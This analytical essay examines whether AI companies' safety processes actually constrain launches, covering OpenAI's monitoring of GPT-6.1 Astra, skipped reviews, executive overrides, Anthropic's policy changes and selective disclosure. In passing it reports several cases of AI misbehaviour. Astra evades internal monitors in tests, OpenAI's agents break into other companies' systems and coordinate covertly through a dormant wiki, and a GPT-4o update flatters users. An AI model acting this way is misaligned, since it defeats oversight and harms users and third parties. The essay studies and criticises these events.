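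The monitoring system starts with detectors that need little computing power and check the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI models, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes 20% extra computing power, so monitoring $100 million of activity would cost roughly $20 million, though the true figure varies a lot from task to task.

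For the public launch, OpenAI built a system modelled on its internal monitoring that watches customers' tasks and can pause or end them when it detects a serious problem. OpenAI described the computing cost of this version as "significant" but did not estimate it. The framework required protection against unauthorised actions by a Critical model, so that requirement is a plausible reason for building the system. But after its agents had broken into other companies' systems, OpenAI also had good commercial reasons to watch what Astra did for customers.

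The monitoring runs alongside the model's work, so it can act too late to prevent harm. In some of OpenAI's tests, Astra also evaded the internal monitors when researchers told it to try. These weaknesses affect the product's safety, but they don't weaken the monitoring as evidence that OpenAI changed its plans.

#### Limited access

According to Fortune (2026), the small group that first got Astra's most advanced hacking functions included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme. OpenAI declined to name the companies. Other vetted defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

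Under the restriction, Astra completes only 2.4% of test tasks in writing working exploits for an ordinary user, compared with 92% for a user with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6 Sol shows a similar gap, with 5% for ordinary users and 90% with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI was therefore already withholding this ability from most customers before it rated any model Critical. Astra's launch was new in making even vetted defenders wait while a smaller group tried the functions first.

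### Could a developer stage a required safeguard?

A required safeguard may be the easiest intervention to fake, because the company keeps its launch date and its reviewers can "require" a filter that already exists. An announcement alone therefore deserves little weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of launches under a binding process come with a newly required safeguard, and that 50% do under a non-binding process because companies relabel ordinary improvements. The likelihood ratio is only 1.2. Suppose instead that an observer counts only safeguards that add at least 10% to the cost of running the model and that satisfy a rule written before the work began. If the figures fall to 20% and 4%, the ratio is 5.

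Anthropic's early start on its classifiers looks more like a response to its policy than a sign of staging, even though the company published its research on them in January 2025 and didn't announce them as required protections until May. It had adopted the policy in September 2023, and the researchers cited the policy as the reason for their work. The filters also used extra computing power for as long as they ran, so they were a bigger commitment than a one-off announcement.

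A developer can also appear to comply by changing the rule to fit what it has already built. This suspicion applies more to Anthropic's security standard than to its filters. Anthropic amended the policy on 14 May 2025, about a week before Opus 4 came out, so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company still made real changes, including a rule that a second person must approve each request for access to model weights. But if Karnofsky is right that Anthropic could have met the lower standard without its most distinctive new control, the standard required less than the list of measures suggests.

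Even a genuine safeguard may not run everywhere. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were switched off on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had said in its safeguards report that it would check whether its protections were consistent across its products. The gap does not suggest that the company built the classifiers for show, given their expense, but an observer who assumed they covered everything would have been wrong during that period.

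For Astra, the objection is strongest against the limits on hacking functions, because most of those limits predated the Critical rating. It is weakest against the extra internal monitoring, which OpenAI imposed after the finding and which took computing power its researchers could have used for other work. The monitoring of customers' tasks is harder to judge. If a launch plan from July already included it, the August finding added little, but if the plan omitted it, OpenAI changed the product in the four weeks before launch.

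## Overrides, skipped reviews and changed rules

A safety process can fail to change a decision in four main ways. Staff can take a step without the required review. Someone senior can reverse the reviewers' recommendation. The people who assess a model or interpret the rules can settle on a convenient answer that the evidence or the wording does not really support. Finally, the company can change a rule before having to follow it.

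| Failure | Trace it leaves | Who can usually see the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped review | A model in use, with no review dated before that use | Staff, unless one of them talks |
| Override | A recommendation and a later decision that conflict | People with access to internal records |
| Bent finding or reading | Often a complete file in which the doubtful cases all come out the same way | Someone who can reassess the evidence, or anyone if the dispute is about published wording |
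| Changed rule | Two versions of the safety framework | Anyone |

Changed rules therefore get a lot of public attention, while most of what outsiders know about skipped reviews comes from former insiders, journalists and one lawsuit.

### GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor at the time, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. According to Microsoft, the two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and the board would review any model that reached one before the model was first released or used in further products. They applied this procedure to several models, including GPT-4.

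In 2022, months before GPT-4's public launch, Microsoft tested the model on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. The users were members of the public who did not know they were trying a new model. A review before first release is supposed to cover that kind of exposure, although Microsoft could perhaps have argued that a limited test was not a release.

Accounts differ on OpenAI's part in the test. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker, reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. If so, OpenAI's staff gave sensible advice but could not enforce it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, stated that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, allowed the test. In that case,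 he helped Microsoft get around a board that OpenAI had co-founded.

OpenAI's directors also heard about the test by accident. According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, an employee told one of the independent directors after a board meeting. Altman had attended the meeting without mentioning the test. Madhyamam identified the director as Tasha McCauley and quoted the researcher Jacob Hilton calling the breach "kind of completely ignored". Microsoft at first denied that the Indian test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had.

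This reaction reflects worse on the process than the skipped review does. Any large company will occasionally miss a step, particularly when a partner controls the product. A company that took the rule seriously would then find out how the board's review was skipped, tell the directors and make a repeat harder. The published accounts don't describe any of these steps. A late review also could not have undone all the effects of the test. Mowshowitz argued that records of what the model did in the test ended up in training data and may have permanently influenced later AI models.

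### What the board heard about GPT-4's features

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director at the time, later learned that the safety board had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book about OpenAI.

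This does not show that OpenAI released two features without approval. Staff may have held them back until the reviewers were satisfied, in which case the review worked but the directors received false information about it. If the features went out anyway, OpenAI skipped or overrode a review. Comparing the dates of the joint board's approvals with the dates customers first got each feature would show which happened.

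Giving the board false information would be serious even if no feature went out early, because the board is the only body at OpenAI that can reverse the chief executive's decisions, and directors have no reason to re-examine something they believe the reviewers have approved. In a 2024 podcast, Toner said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, and that this made it basically impossible for directors to know how well those processes worked.

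OpenAI replied that it was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues. It pointed to an independent review of the board's decision to fire Altman in November 2023, which had concluded that the decision was not based on concerns about product safety or the pace of development (Meyer (2024), in *Sam Altman's reputation gets dragged further into the mud*). That conclusion is about why the directors fired Altman, so it doesn't show whether he misinformed them about the safety reviews.

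### Testimony in Musk v. Altman

In May 2026, some of these disputes came up in court. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns the rival developer xAI, had sued OpenAI and Altman, claiming they had betrayed the company's charitable purpose. Unlike anonymous sources in a news story, witnesses face penalties for lying, but Musk's lawyers chose which witnesses to call and had an incentive to pick people with complaints about Altman.

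The most specific testimony came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, in a recorded deposition that the court heard on 6 May. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati answered "no". She had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's. She then made sure the model went to the board, according to AI Directory.

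On this account, Altman made a false statement that could have led to a skipped review, but Murati, a senior colleague, prevented that by asking the lawyer directly. This is mildly encouraging about the process, since the company followed its rule despite what the chief executive had said. But that depended on Murati's decision to check, and she has since left the company.

Other accounts of the episode leave out how it ended. Press reports identify the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told an expert witness, the law professor David Schizer, to assume that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe (Piedmont Exedra). He was giving an opinion based on Molo's assumptions, not testifying that they were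 true, and Murati's account contradicts the assumption that there was no review.

McCauley also testified in a deposition that Altman had wrongly claimed that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo needed no review. SarkariForms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a repost of a Business Insider article, connects this testimony with a launch in India. The article probably merges two events, because the Indian test took place in 2022 and OpenAI did not announce GPT-4 Turbo until November 2023. Counting every press report as a separate incident would overstate the number of skipped reviews.

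Mowshowitz thought that exempting GPT-4 Turbo from review would not have been crazy, but that misreporting a lawyer's opinion was unacceptable. That seems right. Companies update their models constantly, and reviewing every small change would waste time. But someone has to decide which updates are small, and the company should write down who decided and why. If the legal team had put its opinion in writing, Murati would not have needed to compare two people's memories.

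Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, testified that the company had become less focused on research and more on products, but that xAI's approach to safety was probably worse. In 2024, OpenAI dissolved Campbell's team, which prepared for the risks of very advanced AI, and a second long-term safety team. About half of Campbell's colleagues left the company instead of taking other jobs there. These changes are relevant to how much safety expertise OpenAI kept, but long-term research teams don't usually decide whether a particular model is ready, so closing them is weak evidence about whether release reviews were binding.

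There are reasons to take Murati's testimony seriously despite the setting. Murati runs a competing company, but testified to having wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023, and pressed the directors to justify firing him (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026)). An innocent explanation is still possible, since a lawyer might have said that no law required a review, and Altman might have taken this to mean that the company's own rules did not require one either.

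OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to damage it as a competitor of xAI. Altman also testified, and witnesses at the trial repeatedly questioned both his and Musk's trustworthiness (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*). The jury rejected Musk's suit later that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The suit was about OpenAI's change from a charity to a for-profit company, so the verdict does not settle what Altman said to Murati.

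### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case resembling an override comes from OpenAI. On 25 April 2025, the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

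OpenAI published a detailed account the following week. Before the launch, the automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a comparison with the old version seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

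The testers had expressed unease, but OpenAI did not describe a formal recommendation to hold the launch, so this was not quite an override. Some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy, and none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. A manager who reads "this feels a bit off" next to good test results and approves the launch has not clearly rejected anyone's advice. The case shows how a warning can have no effect without anyone deciding to ignore it, because the people who notice the problem have no way to turn an impression into a recommendation that someone must answer.

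The users' approval was also poor evidence against the testers' concern. People often enjoy flattery, so they may prefer a sycophantic model when they compare versions. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thought this might have weakened the training that had kept sycophancy in check. In deciding to launch, OpenAI relied on user feedback similar to the ratings that may have caused the problem.

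After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI changed its rules and promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was a matter of judgement and comparison tests with users looked good. The promise may be the closest thing to a written rule behind the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra seventeen months later, although OpenAI attributed that decision to the model's test results. If the two are connected, the failed GPT-4o launch in 2025 made a later block more likely, so it is not only evidence against OpenAI.

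### One week to test GPT-4o

A year before that update, OpenAI reviewed the original GPT-4o, but the review may have been too short to change anything. OpenAI launched the model in May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date company leaders had chosen. The team had about a week to assess catastrophic risks, and invitations to the launch party went out before the team had finished.

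OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. An employee who worked on the tests told the newspaper that the team had completed them, though the company had since concluded that this was not the best way to do it. OpenAI said it would have launched an earlier version of the model if the tests had gone badly.

If OpenAI had a safe fallback ready, it could have kept the launch date and the party and still changed what it released, so planning the party in advance does not prove that the test result did not matter. The earlier version would have needed to pass the tests itself, and the testers would have needed enough time to notice a problem in the new one. An internal plan from before the test week that named the earlier version, together with that version's test results, would make this defence convincing. If the company only thought of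 the fallback later, the tests were much less likely to affect the launch.

A clean result is also weaker evidence that a model is safe when the review was short. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thorough month of testing would find 90% of serious problems and a rushed week would find 50%. If one model in ten has a serious problem, about 1% of the models that pass the month of testing would still have one, compared with about 5% of those that pass the rushed week. Both reviews would be recorded as complete and favourable, so an outsider would have only the dates as a reason to trust the rushed one less.

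### Pressure to find that a model is safe

Even with plenty of time, reviewers may find it hard to reach a conclusion that would be disastrous for their employer. In February 2026, Holden Karnofsky described this pressure at Anthropic when he explained why he had pushed for a new version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

Two high thresholds in Anthropic's old policy worried Karnofsky, one for models that could help state weapons programmes and another for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. People generally understood the policy to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers for a model beyond either threshold. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would reach these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, possibly for years,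 or restricting the company's work so severely that the effect would be much the same.

Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have done Anthropic enormous damage. Karnofsky felt great pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wished it were not in that position.

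Even if both statements are true, the decisions as a whole may be biased. Tests of dangerous abilities often give results that a reasonable person could read either way, and reviewers could read all of these as reassuring while each decision remained defensible on its own. Suppose unbiased reviewers would clear 95% of models below a threshold and 20% of those above it, while reviewers under pressure would clear 99% and 60%. If an observer initially thought a model equally likely to be above or below the threshold, clearance by unbiased reviewers should raise the probability that it is below to 83%, but clearance by reviewers under pressure should raise it only to 62%.

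This kind of failure is hard to detect because the paperwork may be complete and the arguments sound. An outsider could look for it by giving the same test results to assessors who have no stake in the launch and counting the ambiguous cases they would have decided differently. Disagreement with the company in both directions is probably due to ordinary uncertainty, but if nearly all the disagreements are about models that the company cleared, pressure is a more likely explanation.

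A stricter rule can make the finding that triggers it less trustworthy, unless somebody outside the company makes the finding. In 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. The company could be this cautious because crossing the threshold meant running expensive filters and tightening security. It would have found the same caution far harder if crossing the threshold had meant stopping work for years.

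### GPT-5.3-Codex

Companies can also weaken a rule by the way they interpret it. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High for hacking ability. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. If so, OpenAI may also have broken the California law that requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

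The missing safeguards were against the model's own misbehaviour. The framework requires them at the High level before large-scale internal use. OpenAI replied that it needed them only when a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, citing indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law, and acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

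The critics have the more natural reading of the text. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, said that the rule did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI's reading has a sensible purpose, because a model that can only work for a few minutes at a time has less opportunity to carry out a harmful plan of its own. But a company that thinks a rule needs a condition can add it before a model triggers the rule. If the company announces the condition alongside the model, outsiders can't tell whether the condition guided the decision or was added to justify it.

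OpenAI's defence also depends on two separate judgements, that the condition belongs in the rule and that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company had no direct test for long-range autonomy. Anthropic's ASL-3 rule handled the same kind of uncertainty in the opposite way, by requiring safeguards until the company had ruled out the dangerous ability. Under a rule like that, OpenAI would have needed very convincing evidence from indirect tests before it could leave the safeguards off.

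OpenAI says that the model went through the whole process and that the Safety Advisory Group agreed with the finding, which is the strongest point in the company's favour. If this is true, nobody overrode the reviewers. A record of the group's discussion from before the launch would show whether its members had decided that the requirement did not apply or had not noticed it until the critics did.

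This dispute was possible only because OpenAI had published both its rules and an account of the model's safeguards. A company with vaguer rules would have been much harder to accuse. Comparing developers by the number of alleged violations without allowing for this will penalise the ones that make checkable commitments.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Companies can avoid awkward findings altogether by changing the rule. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dropping its 2023 promise to pause if a model became too dangerous for the available safeguards.

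Anthropic gave three main reasons. The science of testing was too uncertain to show clearly when a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Governments had become more interested in growth and competition than in safety rules. And one company might not be able to achieve the strongest protections in the old policy without help from governments or the rest of the industry. Anthropic also argued that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

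Karnofsky also said that early supporters of such policies, including him, had imagined that a model would cross a recognisable line, and that a company's decision to stop would then alarm governments into acting. He now expects a long period in which a company can't show that its models are safe but can't convince anyone that they are dangerous either. Anthropic had been in this position with weapons-related risks since May 2025. A company that paused during such a period might seem to be raising a false alarm, and some of its rivals would see an opportunity.

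#### Did the promise ever bind?

Critics responded that a rule a company can change whenever it likes was never a constraint. They argued that a promise to pause is useful only when pausing would hurt the company, and that Anthropic dropped its promise as that time approached. Mowshowitz argued that the company had broken promises people relied on and made future ones harder to trust, though he credited it with announcing the change in advance.

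Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and earlier versions said it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. Karnofsky emphasised this, but he also accepted that many people had understood the policy as a firm commitment to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The right to revise the policy is a fair defence against a charge of breaking a contract, but a weaker one against complaints from people who joined the company or publicly supported it because of what they thought it had promised.

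The critics' argument goes too far if it covers the whole policy. A company can cancel a budget or a deadline, yet both affect what its staff do in the meantime. The Responsible Scaling Policy very probably led Anthropic to build stronger filters than it would have otherwise, so it did bind the company in that case, even though the company could have revised it. How hard it is to change a rule matters more than the formal right to change it. Employees might object, journalists might write about the change, and the company might lose officials' trust. Together, these can be enough to protect a moderately expensive commitment.

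They were not enough to protect the promise to pause. As far as the public knows, the promise never stopped Anthropic from training or releasing a model, and the company removed it before it was tested. Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any leading developer would pause for long on its own because of such a policy. If he is right, Anthropic was never likely to keep the promise, and outsiders who treated it as a reliable constraint were mistaken.

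#### Can a rigid rule make things worse?

Karnofsky's main reply is that binding rules can damage safety. The people who write a rule have to guess what will be important years later, and a wrong guess can keep staff from working on more urgent dangers. Employees who find a rule unreasonable may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. If it does the business a lot of harm and achieves little, they may come to resent safety work in general. A rule with an extreme penalty also discourages honest findings, as the two high thresholds showed.

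He therefore prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable. The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of planned safety improvements. The company can revise the roadmap, but says it will try not to weaken it merely because it has failed to make the improvements. He thinks this can work because the old policy's public goals influenced staff much more than the threat of a pause did. Missing a goal would still embarrass the company and could affect people's performance reviews.

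This is a good argument against badly designed rules, and Anthropic's experience supports it to some extent, but it is less convincing against firm limits in general. Achievable goals work well for tasks that leaders want to finish but might neglect, whereas a limit is most useful when leaders strongly want to do something unsafe. Fear of embarrassment may push a company to build a filter on time, but it is unlikely to stop the company from releasing a model its revenue depends on. Karnofsky accepts that the roadmap may turn out to be a weaker incentive and that the text doesn't require a company to write a good one.

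A middle option was to keep the promise and openly invoke the exception when the time came. Karnofsky thought this would not obviously have been wrong, but he rejected it because staff would have been working to two incompatible plans. He also expected that invoking the exception would alarm nobody and would teach other companies that they could drop such promises once they became inconvenient. However, his choice meant that outsiders lost a clear signal. Going ahead without the required safeguards would have meant an obvious violation or an explicit exception under the old policy, whereas under the new one the decision can appear as a judgement in a long report.

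Nine months later, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, although no promise required it to. A company can therefore slow down without having committed itself in advance. The old promise may still have been necessary, because the company's leaders chose this delay themselves, and six weeks is far less than the pause that Karnofsky thought the old thresholds might require.

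#### Judging a change of rule

Some rules are mistakes, so loosening a rule isn't always suspicious. The timing is usually the best clue. Anthropic narrowed its security standard about a week before releasing Opus 4 in May 2025, when it was about to have to meet that standard. The February 2026 change came further ahead of the thresholds it affected, and Karnofsky said he had been arguing for it for about a year, so it is less likely that one particular model prompted it. Still, part of the reason for the change was that the company's leaders expected their models to reach those thresholds soon.

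It also matters whether the company admits that it is weakening a rule. Anthropic was fairly open about the main change in February, and Karnofsky defended it at length under his own name. A developer could go further by publishing an estimate of which past or planned decisions would have come out differently under the old rule. The list would show readers whether the change has much immediate effect and, if the next launch is on it, what the company gained.

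### When an override counts in a process's favour

Changing a rule removes a constraint from every later decision, whereas an override sets aside the reviewers' advice once and leaves the rule in place. So a company that sometimes openly overrides its reviewers may have a better process than one that never needs to. Reviewers can be wrong, and someone has to be able to overrule them. An override counts in the process's favour if the company recorded the reviewers' advice before the decision, wrote down its reasons for rejecting it, had the responsible executive sign those reasons, and told the board.

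If the reviewers write their advice after hearing what the chief executive wants, they may leave out their objection, and the record will not show that they were overridden. The GPT-4o testers' unease would have been far more useful if they had written, before the decision, that they advised against launching until someone had investigated the change in behaviour.

People can check written reasons later if the reasons are specific. "Users in the comparison preferred the update, and we think the testers are reacting to its tone" is specific enough to check, and events proved it wrong within days. "We accept the risk" is not, because it could justify any launch. The executive should write the reasons down before the launch, because afterwards it is too easy to misremember them as better than they were.

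A signature makes one person responsible. OpenAI candidly explained its reasoning for the GPT-4o update but said that "we" made the decision, so the public does not know who weighed the testers' concern against the numbers. With GPT-4 Turbo, a signed statement from the legal team would have protected Altman if his claim was true and immediately shown the claim to be false if it was not.

The report to the board matters most when the chief executive overrules the reviewers, because only the board can overrule the chief executive. The directors need to hear about it while they can still act, preferably from the reviewers as well as the executive. OpenAI's directors learned of the Indian test from an employee in conversation, after it had happened.

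A company that keeps such records can also find out whether its overrides were justified. Suppose reviewers object to 20 launches, five of which would have caused serious harm. An executive who always gives way prevents all five but also holds up 15 harmless launches. One who always overrules the reviewers lets all five through. One who overrules them 12 times, and is right each time, prevents the harm and avoids most of the unnecessary delays. This last executive's 12 overrides would look alarming next to a competitor's log with none, until a reader compared the written reasons with what happened after each launch.

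## How selective disclosure distorts the record

Outsiders almost never see a complete log of a developer's interventions and overrides. They see only the events that someone chose to make public, and most people who make that choice care how the developer looks.

### Who makes an event public

The developer usually decides what to disclose, because it has the documents. Customers, officials and possible recruits may take a delay or a cancelled release as a sign of care, so the company gains from announcing one. It gains very little from announcing that its chief executive overruled the safety reviewers. Staff might resign, and lawyers could use the admission if the model later hurt someone. OpenAI did publish a candid account of its sycophantic GPT-4o update, but users had already seen the problem.

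Companies also keep some interventions quiet. If a developer discloses that it blocked an unannounced model, rivals learn what it was building. Lawyers may object because saying that one model was too dangerous to release could show that the company knew about the same flaw in a model it was already selling. Security staff may object because attackers who hear that a model can defeat a common defence will know that the defence has a weakness. Some interventions also have embarrassing causes. Anthropic's training pause in the summer of 2026 was mostly over when the company disclosed it, and an earlier announcement would have drawn attention to the break-ins that led to it.

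Staff who leak have different motives. They risk their jobs and perhaps a lawsuit, so they tend to reveal things that anger or frighten them rather than reviews that went well. They may also know only part of what happened. A tester might know that the company launched a model over the tester's objection, but not that two other experts had examined the objection and disagreed.

Litigants can force people to testify, as Musk's lawyers did with Murati, but they look for whatever helps their case. If nobody sues a developer, or it settles early, there is no such testimony.

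Outside reviewers see far more than the public does, and they usually have less to gain from a particular answer. But they depend on the developer for access, and they often have to let it remove confidential material before they publish. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic to be independent, citing METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A reviewer in that position might soften its conclusions to be invited back. METR has nonetheless criticized Anthropic publicly, writing in May that the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report about automated research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026).

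Outsiders occasionally find evidence that a company has not disclosed. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used a dormant German wiki to coordinate with each other. The public learned of this only because independent researchers found it. Such discoveries are possible only when an event leaves traces outside the company, and a decision to override the safety process leaves none unless the model later does visible harm.

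### Six interventions and four overrides

Suppose a developer's safety process leads to six interventions, and its executives override the reviewers four times to release a model. The true ratio is 1.5 interventions for every override. If the company has an 80% chance of disclosing each intervention and a 10% chance of disclosing each override, the public sees an average of 4.8 interventions and 0.4 overrides, a ratio of 12 to 1. Everything the company publishes is accurate, but this ratio is eight times the true one because the company is eight times as likely to disclose an intervention as an override.

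A reader who knew both disclosure rates could recover the true counts by dividing each disclosed count by its rate (4.8 / 0.8 = 6 and 0.4 / 0.1 = 4). Outsiders have to guess the rates, and the table shows what they would conclude about this developer from different guesses.

| Guessed rate for interventions | Guessed rate for overrides | Estimated interventions | Estimated overrides | Estimated ratio |
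|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 4.8 | 0.4 | 12 to 1 |
| 80% | 20% | 6 | 2 | 3 to 1 |
| 80% | 10% (correct) | 6 | 4 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 80% | 5% | 6 | 8 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 50% | 10% | 9.6 | 4 | 2.4 to 1 |

Mistakes about the smaller rate matter most. If a reader guesses 75% instead of 80% for interventions, the ratio comes out at 1.6 to 1, which is nearly right. But the same five-point error for overrides, guessing 5% instead of 10%, would lead the reader to conclude that the executives won more often than the reviewers did.

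If the company has a 10% chance of disclosing each of its four overrides, there is about a 66% chance (0.9^4) that the public sees none and about a 29% chance that it sees exactly one. Even a reader who guesses the disclosure rate correctly will estimate zero overrides in the first case and ten in the second, neither of which is close to the actual four.

A public record without overrides is therefore weak evidence that there were none. If each override has a 10% chance of being disclosed, a company with one override would show a clean record 90% of the time, compared with 66% for a company with four. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.4, so an observer who thought the two cases equally likely would, after seeing a clean record, be 58% confident that the company had one override rather than four. Even a company with 28 overrides would have about a 5% chance of showing none.

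### Why leaks don't correct the record

Adding leaks to the company's own disclosures can make the record more accurate, but it is still incomplete. In the example, suppose staff leak 60% of overrides and only 2% of interventions, regardless of what the company discloses. An override then stays secret only if the company doesn't disclose it and nobody leaks it, which happens 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.4). The public learns of about 2.6 overrides and 4.8 interventions. That ratio, 1.9 interventions per override, is much closer to the truth than the ratio from the company's disclosures alone.

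But this is luck, because the leaks have a bias of their own, and whether it cancels the company's bias depends on the size of each. If the company were more secretive and disclosed only 30% of its interventions, then with the same leaks the public would learn of about 1.9 interventions and 2.6 overrides. The reviewers would appear to have lost most of the time, even though they usually prevailed.

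How much leaks also depends on factors unrelated to safety, such as how many people left on bad terms and how many journalists cover the company. OpenAI has been through a boardroom crisis and a trial and has been the subject of a book, so the public knows much more about its skipped reviews and internal disputes than about those of most rivals. Anyone who ranked developers by their known failures would rate OpenAI as worse than a more careless company whose employees never disclose its failures.

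Ecologists can estimate the size of an animal population from two incomplete samples. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Using company disclosures and leaks as the two samples would give an unreliable count of overrides, because the method requires the samples to be independent and these are not. Suppose a company disclosed two overrides, leakers revealed four, and one appeared in both lists. The method would give a total of 2 × 4 / 1 = 8. But staff often leak an event because the company has kept quiet about it, which makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high. Companies also confirm events because someone has leaked them, and this makes the estimate too low by increasing the overlap.

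### When silence is bad news

Readers can sometimes draw conclusions from what a company leaves out. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, showed that readers should treat silence as the worst possible news under three conditions: everyone knows that the company has the information, the company can prove what it discloses, and disclosure costs nothing.

Suppose everyone knows that each developer has counted its overrides, and every number from zero to ten is equally likely. If all developers kept quiet, readers would assume the average, five. Developers with fewer than five would then gain by publishing. Once they did, readers would assume that the silent developers had between five and ten, or 7.5 on average, so developers with five, six or seven would publish too. This would continue until only a developer with ten overrides had nothing to gain by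 publishing.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a company may still withhold bad news if outsiders can't tell whether it has anything to disclose. Suppose that in a given year 60% of developers have no serious disagreement between reviewers and executives, 20% have executives who accept the reviewers' objection, and 20% have executives who override it. The developers that accepted an objection say so, and the other 80% stay silent. A quarter of the silent developers overrode their reviewers, so silence raises the probability of an override only from 20% to 25%. Developers that had no disagreement can't easily distinguish themselves from those that overrode an objection, because no document proves that nobody objected.

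If outsiders learned that a particular silent company had such a disagreement, they could conclude that it had overridden its reviewers, even without seeing the objection itself.

Most of what an outsider wants to know about a safety process is closer to Dye's case. The public doesn't know whether reviewers ever objected to a launch, or how often. A few documents, such as the Safety Advisory Group's unpublished recommendation on Astra's launch, come closer to the conditions that Grossman and Milgrom described. Readers can hold OpenAI's silence about that recommendation slightly against the company, but they have two reasons not to assume the worst. Reviewers may write less frankly if they expect the public to read their advice, and if a company keeps all such advice private, outsiders can infer little from its silence about any one recommendation.

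### Sixty-one refused drugs

Medicine offers an unusually good measurement of selective disclosure, because a regulator could compare what companies published with what it had told them. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. These letters were confidential at the time, so the public mostly relied on the company's press release, if there was one. *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (Clinical Research News, 2015) noted that in Europe, the law required the regulator to publish its reasons.

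In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), Peter Lurie, then an associate commissioner at the FDA, and colleagues examined all 61 applications for which the agency's drug centre first issued a non-approval letter between August 2008 and June 2013. They divided the letters and the press releases into separate statements and checked which ones matched.

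Companies issued no press release for 18% of the letters, according to AJMC's *Should FDA's Complete Response Letter Be Public Knowledge?* (2015). When they did issue one, it usually left out most of the FDA's reasons. Only 14% of the FDA's statements had a match in a press release. The share was little higher for more serious subjects, at 16% for statements about whether the drug worked and 15% for statements about its safety. Lurie told The Rheumatologist that companies didn't mention most findings that linked a drug to a higher death rate.

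Lurie told Managed Healthcare Executive (2015) that what the companies published was typically accurate but gave an incomplete account of the FDA's reasons. Some press reports instead made the 14% sound like the share of the companies' statements that were true.

The companies were much more open about requests for new clinical trials. Fierce Biotech's *Turns out drugmakers don't tell the whole truth about FDA rejections* reported that, of the 32 letters that asked for a new trial, 59% had a press release that mentioned the request. Companies may have disclosed these requests because a new trial can postpone a drug for years, and investors would soon have noticed the delay.

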